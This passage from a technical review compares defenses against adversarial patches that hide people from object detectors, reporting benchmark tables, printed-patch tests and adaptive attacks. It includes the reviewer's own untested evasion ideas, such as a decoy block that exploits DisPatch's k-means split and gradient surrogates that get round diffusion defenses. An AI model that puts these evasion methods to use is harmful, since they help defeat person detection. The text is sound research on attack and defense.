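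Some of the gap may come from the reimplementation, since Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild DIFFender from the paper and incomplete released code. Patch size is another likely reason. DIFFender compares the denoised images in their compressed form, where a patch 32 pixels wide on a small pedestrian covers only about 4 by 4 cells. The original test patches took up 5% of the image and covered far more cells.

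### Regenerating the whole image

*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order of the steps by repainting the entire image before deciding which pixels to change.

It scales the image to 512 by 512 pixels and divides it into a checkerboard of 32 by 32 cells. A latent diffusion model, which like Stable Diffusion works on compressed images, repaints the white cells using the black ones as context, and in a separate pass repaints the black cells from the white ones. Joining the repainted cells gives a regenerated image $\tilde I$. For each pixel, DisPatch measures how far the color has moved from the original image $I$:

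$$D[i,j]=\big\|I[i,j]-\tilde I[i,j]\big\|_2$$

DisPatch smooths these distances and splits the pixels into two groups with k-means, a method for minimizing the spread within each group. It then replaces only the pixels in the group with larger distances, using their regenerated versions. It uses no example patches, but Ma and colleagues assume that the diffusion model and the detector were trained on the same data, here COCO.

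Because k-means always returns two groups, DisPatch marks something even when there is no patch. If the distances in a clean image were spread evenly from 0 to 0.10, the split would fall at 0.05 and DisPatch would replace half the image. Ma and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the regenerated background resembles the original, and their scores support the claim.

The table gives percentages averaged over three detectors. The hiding attacks are on INRIA images of people. The false-object attacks are the untargeted ones in APRICOT, for which a lower rate is better.

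| Defense | mAP, clean | mAP, hiding attacks | Success rate, false objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 68.6 | 42.4 |
| SAC | 92.4 | 70.1 | 41.1 |
| Jedi | 94.2 | 83.4 | 33.7 |
| NutNet | 94.3 | 81.2 | 25.0 |
| PAD | 93.9 | 87.2 | 33.8 |
| DisPatch | 95.1 | 89.3 | 24.8 |

DisPatch raises the clean score, possibly because regeneration moves images closer to the detector's training data. PAD scored higher than DisPatch on patterned clothing with Faster R-CNN (88.8 versus 81.8). But DisPatch took 0.32 seconds per image on an A100 GPU, while PAD took more than a minute. DisPatch needs only five denoising steps, and using 50 made it ten times slower without improving the score.

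The regenerated pixels still depend on the patch, so the attacker keeps some influence over them, unlike with inpainting over a fully masked patch. Each cell is 16 pixels wide, so a patch of 100 by 100 pixels covers about 39 cells, and the model uses roughly half of them as context while it repaints the rest. Ma and colleagues note that patch-like patterns sometimes remain visible in the output but no longer fool the detector.

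### The adaptive attack on DisPatch

Ma and colleagues attacked DisPatch with a combined loss, $\mathcal L_{attack}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{DisPatch}$. The second term is the average distance between the patch and its regenerated version, so minimizing it favors patches that regeneration leaves unchanged. The table gives YOLOv3's mAP for a noisy patch and a naturalistic one.

| Weight α | Noisy patch, no defense | Noisy patch, DisPatch | Naturalistic patch, no defense | Naturalistic patch, DisPatch |
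|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (non-adaptive) | 49.8 | 90.3 | 70.7 | 84.0 |
| 0.5 | 76.1 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 84.5 |
| 1 | 80.2 | 90.8 | 80.8 | 86.4 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 90.4 | 82.6 | 86.8 |

No adaptive patch did more damage than the non-adaptive one. As α rose, DisPatch marked less of the patch, but the patch also lost most of its effect on the undefended detector. The gradients of the two loss terms conflicted almost throughout the optimization, and the losses had not converged after 5,000 iterations. Ma and colleagues conclude that evading the defense and fooling the detector are largely contradictory goals.

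That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Apart from the limits on pixel values, the two gradients must cancel wherever the combined loss is at its minimum, so they point in opposite directions even at the attacker's best compromise. The tested weights were also too coarse. The noisy patch had already lost most of its effect at α = 0.5, so the useful weights for this patch probably lie between 0 and 0.5, where Ma and colleagues ran no tests. Their penalty also covers the whole distance, not only the part that gets a pixel marked, which needlessly removes much of the attacker's freedom.

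An attacker could also exploit k-means, whose dividing line depends on all the distances in the image. Suppose the background pixels have a distance of 0.05 and a patch of 10,000 pixels has a distance of 0.25. K-means separates the two, and DisPatch replaces the whole patch. If the attacker fills a 40-by-40-pixel block inside the patch with random saturated colors, the model can't predict them, so it might paint the block mid-gray, which gives a distance of about 0.85.

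K-means compares splits by their squared error, the sum of squared deviations from each group's mean. Putting the whole patch in one group gives an error of 484, while putting only the block in one group and the rest of the patch with the background gives 325. The better split therefore marks only the 1,600 decoy pixels and leaves 84% of the patch in place. This hand calculation ignores the smoothing step, and k-means sometimes stops at the worse split. Ma and colleagues didn't test such a patch.

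### Repairing with latent diffusion

A diffusion model can also be used only to fill in the area a patch covered. In *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness*, Kazoom, Birman and Hadar (2024) used segmentation to find the patch and a latent diffusion model to restore the image beneath it. They placed each patch at the center of an object's box, a position favored by a search over sensitive image regions. The patches lowered YOLOv5's average detection confidence by 22.06%. SAC raised it by 3.45%, ordinary inpainting by 5.05% and latent diffusion by 26.61%. Kazoom and colleagues report that latent diffusion left confidence higher than before the attack.

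They think the diffusion model often draws an object's features better than the original photograph shows them. A generator that draws typical objects would make a detector more confident, but higher confidence doesn't show whether the boxes are right or whether the model also draws objects that weren't there. The attack optimizes and places the patch against YOLOv5 alone, so these figures apply to an attacker who ignores the defense.

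### What an attack through a diffusion model needs

An attacker who wants exact gradients has to backpropagate through every denoising step. Normally this means storing the network's intermediate results for each step until the backward pass. If one step needs 5 GB, a series of 50 needs 250 GB, more than a single GPU holds. The attacker can instead store only the image between steps and recompute each step during the backward pass, which keeps memory near 5 GB but roughly doubles the forward computation. BPDA takes less computation because it replaces the full series with a shorter one or a simpler network in the backward pass.

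Randomness is the other obstacle, because the defense draws new noise every time it runs. Suppose that, over many draws, the gradient at one pixel averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw gives the wrong sign 46% of the time. Averaging 100 draws reduces this to 16%, and averaging 400 to about 2%. An attack that uses too few draws therefore updates the patch almost at random. The attacker should also test the finished patch on fresh draws, since a patch that works on one draw may fail on the next.

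Earlier papers on diffusion purification, such as DiffPure, reported high robustness to small changes across the whole image. Lee and Kim (2023) and *DiffAttack* (2023) re-evaluated such methods with stronger attacks and found them less robust than claimed.

A thorough attack takes a lot of computation, which explains some of the shortcuts. At 12 seconds per image, 100 iterations with 20 draws each take almost seven hours for one image, even without the backward pass. For 512 images that is about 142 days on one GPU. But only DIFFender's repair stage uses the full series of diffusion steps. Its localizer uses six one-step estimates per image, so an attack that only tries to corrupt the mask would take far less computation. If that attack succeeds, the patch stays in the image regardless of the repair stage.

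Of the three diffusion papers, *DIFFender* came closest to meeting these requirements. Kang and colleagues averaged over draws and passed gradients through the thresholds. The main text doesn't give the number of draws or the function that stood in for the diffusion process. If the stand-in was the identity for the whole defense, the gradient carried no information about how to evade the localizer. The attack's 100 iterations are also few for a noisy gradient.

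DisPatch is an easier target because it makes two passes of only five denoising steps each, so backpropagating through both fits in memory on a large GPU. Ma and colleagues ran thousands of iterations, but they don't say whether their gradient passed through the diffusion model, and they describe no averaging over random draws.

The DisPatch experiments also suggest a good stand-in for the diffusion model when computing gradients. Replacing the diffusion model with a masked autoencoder, a network that fills in missing parts of an image in one pass, lowered mAP by only about 1%. An attacker could run the real DisPatch forward and compute gradients through the masked autoencoder, which would avoid both the long chain of denoising steps and much of the randomness. The paper reports no such attack.

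### NutNet and the cost of a simple gradient

NutNet also looks for parts of an image that a generative model can't reproduce, but it uses a small autoencoder instead of a diffusion model. The autoencoder works block by block and is trained only on clean images, so it rebuilds ordinary blocks well and patch blocks badly. NutNet then masks the blocks with large reconstruction errors. The training method also discourages the autoencoder from learning to rebuild anything but clean images. NutNet takes less than a hundredth of DIFFender's time per image.

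The autoencoder runs in one pass and its basic form has no randomness, so an attacker can add its reconstruction error to the loss and get a usable gradient. In the benchmark's adaptive tests, NutNet was more vulnerable than DIFFender, although NutNet defended better against ordinary patches.

A more direct attack would search only among patches that the autoencoder can rebuild. Instead of optimizing pixels, the attacker could optimize a short code that the autoencoder's decoder turns into a patch. Naturalistic patches come from a similar search inside an image generator. In tests by Ma and colleagues, NutNet raised YOLOv3's mAP from 49.8 to 80.8 against a noisy patch but only from 70.7 to 74.6 against a naturalistic one. Its gains against naturalistic patches in the benchmark were somewhat larger.

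### PAD, and whether hard gradients protect

PAD needs no training on patches either. It measures the mutual information between neighboring regions, or how much knowing the pixels of one helps predict the pixels of the other, which is usually low between a patch and its surroundings. PAD also recompresses the image and measures how much each region changes, since a pasted patch tends to change differently from the photograph around it. It then uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), the predecessor of the model used in SATED, to help turn the suspicious regions into masks.

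Zheng and colleagues considered SAM's gradients impossible to trace, so the adaptive attack in their benchmark did not use gradients from PAD. Instead, it constrained the patch to match its surroundings in content and texture, which left PAD largely unaffected. They call both PAD and DIFFender relatively robust. They attribute PAD's robustness to its complex model and reliance on content, which make gradients hard to optimize, and DIFFender's to its randomness, which complicates the attack.

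Both explanations describe obstacles to the attacker's optimizer, and neither shows that effective patches are rare. Athalye and colleagues had already broken defenses that combined randomness with steps that block gradients. SAM is a neural network trained with gradients, and an attacker may not need to backpropagate through it, because PAD has no suspicious region to turn into a mask if the mutual-information and compression scores stay low. Computing those scores involves counting and rounding, which block gradients, but both have smooth approximations. For JPEG compression, even the identity function was a good enough substitute when computing gradients.

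The indirect attack was also weak because one universal patch can't match the surroundings of every person in every image. An attacker who knows the surroundings, such as a particular wall or uniform, could match them much more closely.

DIFFender probably let so many non-adaptive patches through that adapting the attack could barely increase its success. This would be a simpler explanation of its result, and the same one may apply to Jedi and Zmask.

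On the other hand, a patch has to resemble its surroundings to escape PAD, which limits its colors and patterns more than evading a trained segmenter does. The benchmark's naturalistic patches showed that such limits weaken an attack. PAD may therefore be somewhat harder to beat than SAC even for an attacker with perfect gradients, but we can't separate this effect from that of the missing gradients using the published attack.

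Heavy computation does little to protect a defense from attack, because an attacker who wants a printed patch only has to optimize it once and can spend weeks on it. The defender has to run the defense on every image. PAD took 32 seconds per image in the benchmark, so one minute of video at 30 frames per second would take 16 hours to process.

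## Tests on unseen patch shapes, sizes and attack methods

A localizer is trained on the patches its builders had, but an attacker may use a patch with another shape, a fainter pattern or a picture of a dog, or may create it with another optimizer. Liu and colleagues tested some of these changes on SAC, always with adaptive attacks. Zheng and colleagues later tested far more varied patches, but optimized them without taking any defense into account.

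### SAC's own tests

Liu and colleagues trained SAC's segmenter on squares and then attacked it with circles, ellipses, rectangles, diamonds and triangles. Each shape had about as many pixels as the square it replaced, so differences in area can't explain the results. They used the union of the raw and completed masks, because the completion step assumes square patches. They report strong robustness against all five shapes, which surprised them.

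In a hand calculation, completion removes all of a circular patch, along with a wide margin of background. Suppose the patch has 10,000 pixels, which makes it 113 pixels wide, and the segmenter marks it perfectly. With the COCO sizes, no square passes at the first limit of 0.1. At the next limit, 0.37, squares 100 and 125 pixels wide pass. Together they cover a region about 143 pixels wide, with twice the area of the circle.

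The SAC paper also tested limits on how far the attacker could change each pixel. The segmenter had trained on patches with the full budget, $\epsilon=1$, and was tested on xView against budgets from 0.1 to 1. As the budget shrank, the patches became harder to see and SAC's performance dropped, though it still did much better than the undefended detector. The paper suggests training on smaller budgets to protect against faint patches. Xu and colleagues' experiments support this, since training on faint patches also prepared their segmenter for conspicuous ones.

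The drop is also evidence that the attack at the full budget was too weak. Any patch allowed by a budget of 0.3 is also allowed by a budget of 1, so the best attack at the full budget does at least as much damage as the best attack at a smaller one. If SAC's mAP was lower at a smaller budget, the full-budget attack missed patches that would have worked better. The step size may be part of the reason. This test used 200 steps of $\epsilon/200$, so each step at the full budget was 0.005, half the size in the main experiments.

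The last test used the MIM and DPatch attacks instead of PGD, again for 200 steps. The table gives mAP for patches of 100 by 100 pixels.

| Attack | COCO, no defense | COCO, SAC | xView, no defense | xView, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 14.4 | 44.0 | 5.3 | 22.1 |
| MIM | 14.2 | 43.5 | 6.5 | 22.1 |
| DPatch | 29.1 | 44.1 | 11.1 | 21.8 |

MIM is PGD with momentum and, as expected, the two gave nearly the same results. DPatch damaged the undefended detector much less than PGD did, but SAC's scores were about the same under both. SAC's scores would be similar across attacks if it removed nearly every patch, because the remaining drop in scores would then come from covered objects and black squares. They would also be similar if none of the three attacks got a useful gradient through the defense.

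All of these patches closely resemble the ones SAC trained on. The attacker optimized each patch for one image from the same dataset, against the same detector, and pasted it at a random location. The patches didn't have to be smooth or look like pictures. SAC was also prepared for their area, since the segmenter had trained on 100-pixel squares and the completion step's list of sizes included every size in the test. Liu and colleagues noticed some differences in style, with PGD patches less visible than the others, but a segmenter that recognizes one kind of optimized noise has a good chance of recognizing another.

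### Patches from other attack papers

Zheng and colleagues compared defenses on five kinds of patch with different outlines. T-SEA patches are square. AdvCloak patches are rectangular, and the attack bends them smoothly during optimization so that they survive real-world distortion. AdvSticker is the circular sticker of Brown and colleagues, UPC patches have the shape of a dog, and LAPs look like cartoon figures. The table gives AP for "person" with each defense in place, and higher is better. (The original caption has this the wrong way round, but the accompanying text does not.)

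| Defense | T-SEA, square | AdvSticker, circle | UPC, dog | LAPs, cartoon | AdvCloak, rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 48.89 | 40.42 | 52.36 | 54.20 | 4.17 |
| Ad-YOLO | 67.21 | 61.35 | 69.38 | 64.54 | 18.29 |
| NAPGuard | 78.54 | 75.49 | 74.09 | 77.36 | 52.21 |
| PAD | 79.85 | 78.58 | 84.19 | 85.28 | 59.04 |
| NutNet | 81.94 | 83.12 | 82.83 | 83.42 | 64.14 |
| DIFFender | 57.35 | 62.74 | 67.28 | 61.02 | 27.40 |
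| Jedi | 62.98 | 69.24 | 67.24 | 64.37 | 35.24 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 67.30 | 56.27 | 71.56 | 65.69 | 30.56 |
| Zmask | 73.35 | 70.52 | 70.06 | 64.23 | 42.07 |

AdvCloak's pattern is more likely than its shape to have caused SAC's low score. SAC scored higher on the dog and cartoon patches than on squares. It scored far lower on rectangles, although Liu and colleagues had found that SAC could handle rectangles. Every other defense also had its lowest score on AdvCloak, including several that assume no particular patch shape.

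NAPGuard scored only 1 to 4.5 points lower on circle, dog and cartoon patches than on square ones, but 26 points lower on AdvCloak, which is rectangular. Zheng and colleagues say it does worse on irregular shapes because it draws rectangular boxes and was trained only on rectangular patches, but that doesn't explain the larger drop on AdvCloak.

The comparison lacks scores for an undefended detector, so it doesn't show how much harm each patch does without a defense. AdvCloak may be a stronger attack as well as an unfamiliar one.

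### Retraining on more varied patches

If unfamiliar patterns are the problem, more varied training data should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defenses on their own dataset, leaving out AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, an attack designed for patches on T-shirts. The table shows AP before and after retraining. The training data included the first five attacks in the table, but not the test images.

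| Attack | NAPGuard | Ad-YOLO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 83.61 → 86.31 | 66.61 → 72.47 | 51.82 → 71.61 |
| TC-EGA | 68.51 → 85.30 | 63.49 → 70.91 | 58.16 → 71.36 |
| AdvPatch | 78.45 → 85.10 | 65.54 → 72.07 | 56.53 → 73.29 |
| GNAP | 78.96 → 85.42 | 72.94 → 78.52 | 70.03 → 76.86 |
| DM-NAP | 71.37 → 85.71 | 69.26 → 76.83 | 68.50 → 76.48 |
| AdvCloak (left out) | 52.21 → 73.16 | 18.29 → 22.36 | 4.17 → 71.29 |
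| AdvTshirt (left out) | 50.21 → 70.89 | 8.19 → 37.53 | 34.27 → 64.47 |

Zheng and colleagues report an average gain of 15.09 points across all 21 entries. The average was 9.6 points on the five attacks in the training data and 28.7 on the two left out, where gains were larger mainly because the defenses started so low. SAC's gain on AdvCloak alone makes up a fifth of all the gains added together.

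Ad-YOLO gained the least from retraining. Its AP rose by only 4 points on AdvCloak and was still below 40 on AdvTshirt. Wu and colleagues suspected that Ad-YOLO's many other classes keep it from focusing on patch features, a problem that more training patches would not fix.

Zheng and colleagues also retrained the defenses on two older datasets, APRICOT and GAP. GAP, which Wu and colleagues built for NAPGuard, has 9,266 images with 25 kinds of patch. Each cell gives the AP on AdvCloak, then on AdvTshirt.

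| Training data | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.17 / 34.27 | 18.29 / 8.19 | 52.21 / 50.21 |
| APRICOT | not reported | 14.43 / 17.31 | 43.85 / 41.27 |
| GAP | 63.19 / 45.06 | 21.04 / 29.83 | same as original |
| The benchmark's dataset | 71.29 / 64.47 | 22.36 / 37.53 | 73.16 / 70.89 |

Training on GAP produced most of SAC's gain on AdvCloak, but on AdvTshirt the benchmark's larger training set added another 19 points. Training on APRICOT lowered both of NAPGuard's scores by more than 8 points. APRICOT is small, and its patches aim to make a detector report an object that isn't there, so they are poor training examples for finding patches that hide people. The benchmark's training set is about six times the size of GAP, so comparing the two can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of quantity.

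Zheng and colleagues tested the localizer on patches they had left out of training, but the test otherwise resembled the training data. They drew all the images of people from the same 1,000 photographs and put a patch on every labeled person. AdvCloak and AdvTshirt attack YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, and the training data contained many other patches made against those two detectors. A retrained localizer could therefore learn where on a body patches sit and how large they are, as well as what they look like. If some photographs appeared in both the training and test sets, it had also seen those scenes with other patches. The gain on AdvCloak is good evidence that the localizer can handle new patterns in familiar places, but weaker evidence that it can handle patches in new places, such as a wall behind the person.

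*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) still names unseen patches as a weakness of current defenses and argues that a shortage of patch datasets holds back the development of defenses.

### Naturalistic patches

SAC was trained only on noise patches, so a patch that looks like an ordinary picture is a hard test for it. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) made such patches with Stable Diffusion. They started with a picture generated from a prompt such as "dog". In each round, they added noise to the picture, up to about half of the maximum level, and removed it in three steps under the same prompt. They then pasted the picture onto people in photographs and changed it slightly using the gradient of the detector's confidence, passed back through the denoising steps. The prompt kept the picture looking like a dog. In a survey of 114 people, 69% of the ratings for these patches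 were "natural", compared with 14% for patches from an earlier method based on a generative adversarial network (GAN) and 3% for an optimized noise patch.

They then tested the patches on YOLOv2 with and without SAC, on a scale where the detector scores 100 on clean images.

| Patch | YOLOv2 alone | YOLOv2 with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized noise | 2.68 | 24.53 |
| GAN picture | 12.06 | 16.32 |
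| Diffusion picture | 11.62 | 11.62 |

SAC made no difference against the diffusion patch. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because SAC was trained only on noise. But SAC recovered only 22% of the lost mAP even against the noise patch, so the diffusion patch's natural look isn't the only problem. An unoptimized generated image left YOLOv2 at 62.74 mAP, and a patch of random noise left it at 75.46, so some of the damage comes from covering part of the person.

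The benchmark includes both kinds of naturalistic patch, GNAP made with a GAN and DM-NAP made with Lin and colleagues' method. The table gives the AP averaged over detectors and the pooled overlap between SAC's masks and the true patches, in percent.

| Attack | No defense | SAC | SAC's overlap | PAD | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNAP | 73.48 | 73.47 | 0.07 | 83.15 | 67.51 |
| DM-NAP | 71.23 | 71.42 | 1.32 | 84.59 | 72.08 |
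| T-SEA (noisy) | 36.57 | 48.79 | 21.22 | 73.55 | 47.58 |

SAC found almost nothing on the two naturalistic patches. But these patches also weaken the detector less, so even when SAC misses a dog picture, the detector finds the person wearing it far more often than a person wearing a T-SEA patch that SAC has partly removed. An attacker facing SAC should therefore still choose the noisy T-SEA patch. Against a better localizer, a naturalistic patch can be the stronger attack. With NAPGuard, the AP was 74.01 under the naturalistic DM-NAP patch and 79.21 under T-SEA.

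Naturalistic patches do less harm than other patches, but the difference depends on the detector. The benchmark's DM-NAP left an average AP of 71.23 over 11 detectors, while Lin and colleagues lowered YOLOv2's AP to 11.62. YOLOv2 is among the most vulnerable detectors in the benchmark, with an average AP of 21.73 under attack. A naturalistic patch, such as a picture of a dog, can still be harmful to an older detector.

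### High frequencies or unfamiliar data

Researchers disagree about why localizers miss naturalistic patches. Wu and colleagues attribute the misses to fine detail (high-frequency content) that blends in with the surroundings, while Zheng and colleagues attribute them to training data that contained nothing like these patches.

Zheng and colleagues based their view partly on histograms of the patches' frequency content, which looked much alike for noisy and naturalistic patches. They then measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the mean and spread of the features a classifier extracts from two sets of images and is 0 for identical sets. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the distances were 57 to 75 between the three noisy attacks and 149 to 173 between noisy and naturalistic attacks. The two naturalistic attacks were also far from each other, at 138.

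An exception to this pattern supports their explanation. TC-EGA makes noisy patches, but the ones it made against YOLOv2 were at distances of 142 to 247 from those of all the other attacks. NAPGuard also had more trouble finding them, with an AP of 47.48, compared with 72.87 under T-SEA and 68.44 under AdvPatch. A patch can therefore evade detection by being unusual, even if it doesn't look natural.

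The frequency histograms don't directly test Wu and colleagues' claim, because they measure how much fine detail a patch has, and the claim is about whether that detail blends in with the surrounding pixels. By FID score, the noisy patches for Faster R-CNN were closer to the clean images (91 to 127) than the naturalistic ones were (156 and 159). People would judge the opposite, so FID doesn't measure how natural a patch looks here.

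The retraining results are a better test of why localizers miss naturalistic patches. If the cause were the patches' fine detail, a localizer should still detect them poorly after training on examples. But after retraining, NAPGuard's AP was between 85.10 and 86.31 on all five attacks in the training data, both noisy and naturalistic. This favors the explanation that the patches were unfamiliar, but doesn't settle the question, because NAPGuard's training loss was designed to cope with similar fine detail.

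A defense can also detect patches without learning what they look like. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2023) insert a small picture of an object, such as a zebra, near places where the detector gave a person a score too low to report. They optimize this "canary" so that the detector finds it in clean images but misses it when an adversarial patch is nearby, so a missing zebra signals an attack. They train it on patches from only one attack method and report that it also works against unseen methods, at about 0.1 seconds per image. The canary responds to a patch's effect on the detector, and a new patch must have that effect too. However, it doesn't show which pixels to remove.

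### Larger patches and more of them

In the benchmark, larger patches were easier to find but left the detector with a lower AP after the defense. If a person fills a box of 60 by 160 pixels, a 30 by 30 patch covers 9% of the box and a 60 by 60 patch covers 38%. Even if the defense masks the larger patch perfectly, the detector has to recognize the person from the remaining 62% of the box.

When a patch is smaller than a localizer expects, the defense can mask far more of the image than the patch covers. By hand calculation, if SAC's segmenter perfectly marks a single patch of 12 by 12 pixels, no square passes until the fifth limit, 0.784. SAC then accepts every 25-pixel square that contains the whole patch, and the resulting mask measures 38 by 38 pixels, ten times the area of the patch. On a person 30 pixels wide, that mask would cover the full width of the torso.

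The number of patches matters less. Zheng and colleagues measured the AP of YOLOv3 on images with one, two or three T-SEA patches.

| Defense | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20 | 29.83 | 27.14 |
| SAC | 61.92 | 58.51 | 57.33 |
| Ad-YOLO | 71.08 | 67.42 | 63.84 |
| PAD | 86.57 | 80.24 | 81.31 |
| NAPGuard | 87.37 | 85.23 | 83.10 |
| NutNet | 87.42 | 84.04 | 82.09 |
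| ObjectSeeker | 69.16 | 68.91 | not reported |

When the number of patches rose from one to three, SAC's and NAPGuard's scores fell by 4 to 5 points, about as much as the undefended detector's. The localizers therefore seem to find extra patches about as well as the first. A second patch barely changed the score of ObjectSeeker, the certified defense, but that score was still far below those of PAD, NAPGuard and NutNet. ObjectSeeker exhaustively tries possible patch locations, and Zheng and colleagues say its computation grows exponentially with the number of patches.

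### Why an unseen patch is not an adaptive one

Tests on unseen patches measure how well a localizer handles patches that are new to it, while an adaptive attacker searches specifically for patches that fool it. A defense can therefore improve on either test without improving on the other.

Suppose there are a million harmful patterns and a localizer misses 1% of them. An attacker who picks a pattern without knowing the localizer gets past it 1 time in 100. An attacker who can search for missed patterns needs to find only one of the 10,000. If retraining cuts the share of missed patterns to 0.1%, the chances of the attacker who can't search fall tenfold, but the one who can still has 1,000 patterns to find. The search may or may not take longer, since the number of missed patterns is a poor guide to how easily gradients lead to them.

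The retrained SAC reached an AP of 71.29 on AdvCloak, but Zheng and colleagues optimized those patches against detectors alone, and they report no adaptive attack on a retrained defense. Adaptive attacks did defeat the original SAC, both in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark and in the joint attack by Feng, Jha and Prakash. Retraining on saved images may not help against such attacks. In the ablation by Liu and colleagues, a segmenter trained only on saved images gave little protection against adaptive attacks on COCO.

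Conversely, resisting an adaptive attack doesn't guarantee robustness to unseen patches. SAC withstood its inventors' adaptive attack but lost most of its protection against AdvCloak patches, which weren't designed to evade it. A perfect attacker would have found every patch that works, but a real optimizer explores only the patches near its starting point that its gradients lead to. The adaptive attack on SAC started from noise patches in random corners of COCO images and got nowhere near AdvCloak.

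## Printed patches and clothing that covers most of the body

Most of the tests so far used patches pasted into digital images, where the model receives each pixel exactly as the attacker set it. Printing a patch usually weakens the attack, but the attacker can compensate by covering more of the person, for example with a printed shirt and trousers.

### What printing changes

A printer can't reproduce every color, so some of the attacker's colors shift on paper. Lighting changes them again. If dim light halves all brightness values, neighboring areas of 0.8 and 0.2 reach the camera as 0.4 and 0.1, and the difference between them halves too. From 45 degrees to the side, a patch 25 cm wide looks 18 cm wide. Distance removes detail, because a patch that fills 100 by 100 pixels at 3 meters fills about 33 by 33 at 9 meters, a ninth as many pixels.

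Attackers use EOT to make a patch robust to these changes. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) noted that patterns robust enough to survive them are usually more conspicuous. They left open whether this also makes printed patches easier for a defense to find, and built a dataset to help answer the question.

APRICOT contains 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, each designed to make one of three detectors report a nonexistent object from one of ten classes, such as cat or suitcase. Twenty volunteers took the photographs with their phones in public places in the summer of 2019, choosing their own distances, angles and lighting. The patch appears nearly head-on in 39% of the photographs and at a moderate angle in almost all the rest. An attack succeeds if the detector reports an object that overlaps the patch with an IoU of at least 0.10 and a confidence above 0.30.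 For a targeted attack, the object must also belong to the class the attacker chose.

The table gives success rates in percent for patches tested on the detector they were made against.

| Detector | Targeted, digital | Targeted, printed | Any class, digital | Any class, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50 | 17 | 89 | 43 |
| SSD | 23 | 6 | 70 | 20 |
| RetinaNet | 39 | 3 | 78 | 29 |

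Printing probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The patches filled 5% to 25% of the image in the digital test, but generally only about 2% in the photographs. Braunegg and colleagues had optimized them for sizes of 5% to 50%, so most of the photographed patches were smaller than the smallest size used in optimization.

### SAC on the APRICOT photographs

APRICOT marks each patch only with a box, which isn't enough to train a segmenter, so Liu and colleagues had three annotators outline the patches pixel by pixel and released the result as APRICOT-Mask. They trained a separate SAC segmenter on 742 of the photographs, used 131 more for validation, and tested it on the remaining 138. The test photographs show six other patches and were taken by other photographers.

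SAC lowered the targeted success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%, the lowest of the defenses compared. The adversarially trained detector did slightly worse than the undefended one.

Those percentages mean that the attack succeeded in 11 of 138 photographs without the defense and 3 with it, so the whole improvement comes from eight photographs. The success rate without the defense was low partly because Liu and colleagues protected a version of Faster R-CNN that the attackers had not optimized against, and partly because they counted only detections of the attacker's chosen class. On the Faster R-CNN that Braunegg and colleagues used, the 60 patches together caused a false detection of some class in 38% of photographs, but of the chosen class in only 11%. Counting false detections of any class would probably have given SAC several times as many successful attacks to prevent.

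Nobody had optimized the patches to evade SAC either. Liu and colleagues don't describe any self-adversarial training for this segmenter. Without that training, their digital version gave little protection against adaptive attacks on COCO. APRICOT has no labels for the real objects in its scenes, so this test can't show whether the defense erased any of them.

### The benchmark's printed patches

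Zheng and colleagues physically tested hiding patches under more controlled conditions. They printed 30 kinds of patch and took 540 frames with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 meters, at five light levels, and from angles between 90 degrees left and 90 degrees right. This averages 18 frames per patch, too few to test each patch at every combination of distance, light and angle.

The attacks weakened with distance, and AP rose from about 60 close to the camera to 85 at 9 meters. The defenses did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. A patch seen from the front shows its full pattern, so the lower scores may reflect a stronger attack rather than a weaker localizer.

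Brighter light weakened the attacks and improved the defenses. The lower contrast in dim light should have weakened the patches, but dim light also makes the person harder to see, which may have mattered more.

Defenses that did well on digital images generally did well on printed patches too, except for PAD, which erased people. Zheng and colleagues describe no printed patch made to evade a defense, so the test measures robustness to printing but not to an attacker who knows the defense. They leave patterns printed on clothes to future work.

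### A patch 1.5 times as wide

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* that a printed patch on clothing can also lose most of its effect when the viewing angle changes. Covering the whole garment with the pattern keeps some of it visible to a camera from any side, and gives the attacker a much larger area than the defenses were built for.

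Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*, first tested the effect of area alone on feature norm clipping (FNC), a defense with no localizer. Patches tend to produce feature vectors of unusual length inside a detector. FNC caps that length everywhere in the image, so it doesn't depend on the patch's size.

The width of their standard patch is one-fifth of the diagonal of the person's box. If the box is 60 by 160 pixels, the patch is 34 pixels wide and covers 12% of the box. A patch 1.5 times as wide covers 27%.

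With the standard patch, Faster R-CNN had an AP of 37.30 undefended and above 53 with FNC, even under an adaptive attack. As the patch grew, AP with FNC stayed above 60 against patches made for the undefended detector but dropped quickly against adaptive ones. At 1.5 times the width, FNC gave no significant benefit against the adaptive patch. The non-adaptive patches covered just as much of the person, so coverage doesn't explain the drop.

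### One set of clothes, nine defenses

Zhang and colleagues then tested clothing that covered the torso and legs. They evaluated nine defenses on Faster R-CNN:

- SAC, Jedi, NAPGuard, local gradient smoothing and IDBD (an older method based on entropy), which find suspicious regions of the image and remove or suppress them;
- FNC and APE, which limit unusual features inside the detector;
- UDF, which surrounds the image with a frame trained to counter attacks;
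- a detector adversarially trained on faint noise over the whole image.

Zhang and colleagues tested only FNC and the adversarially trained detector on clothes optimized against them. They also made one set of clothes against an ensemble of these two models and the undefended detector. They tested SAC, Jedi, NAPGuard and the other four defenses only on clothes that had not been optimized against those defenses.

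The digital test used computer-generated people in front of 130 background photographs. The table gives AP for "person". The adversarial clothes in the second column target the undefended detector, except in the rows for FNC and the adversarially trained detector, where they target the defended model in that row.

| Defense | Clothes with a random pattern | Adversarial clothes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.52 | 0.03 |
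| SAC | 48.46 | 0.43 |
| Jedi | 88.65 | 5.32 |
| NAPGuard | 87.35 | 0.08 |
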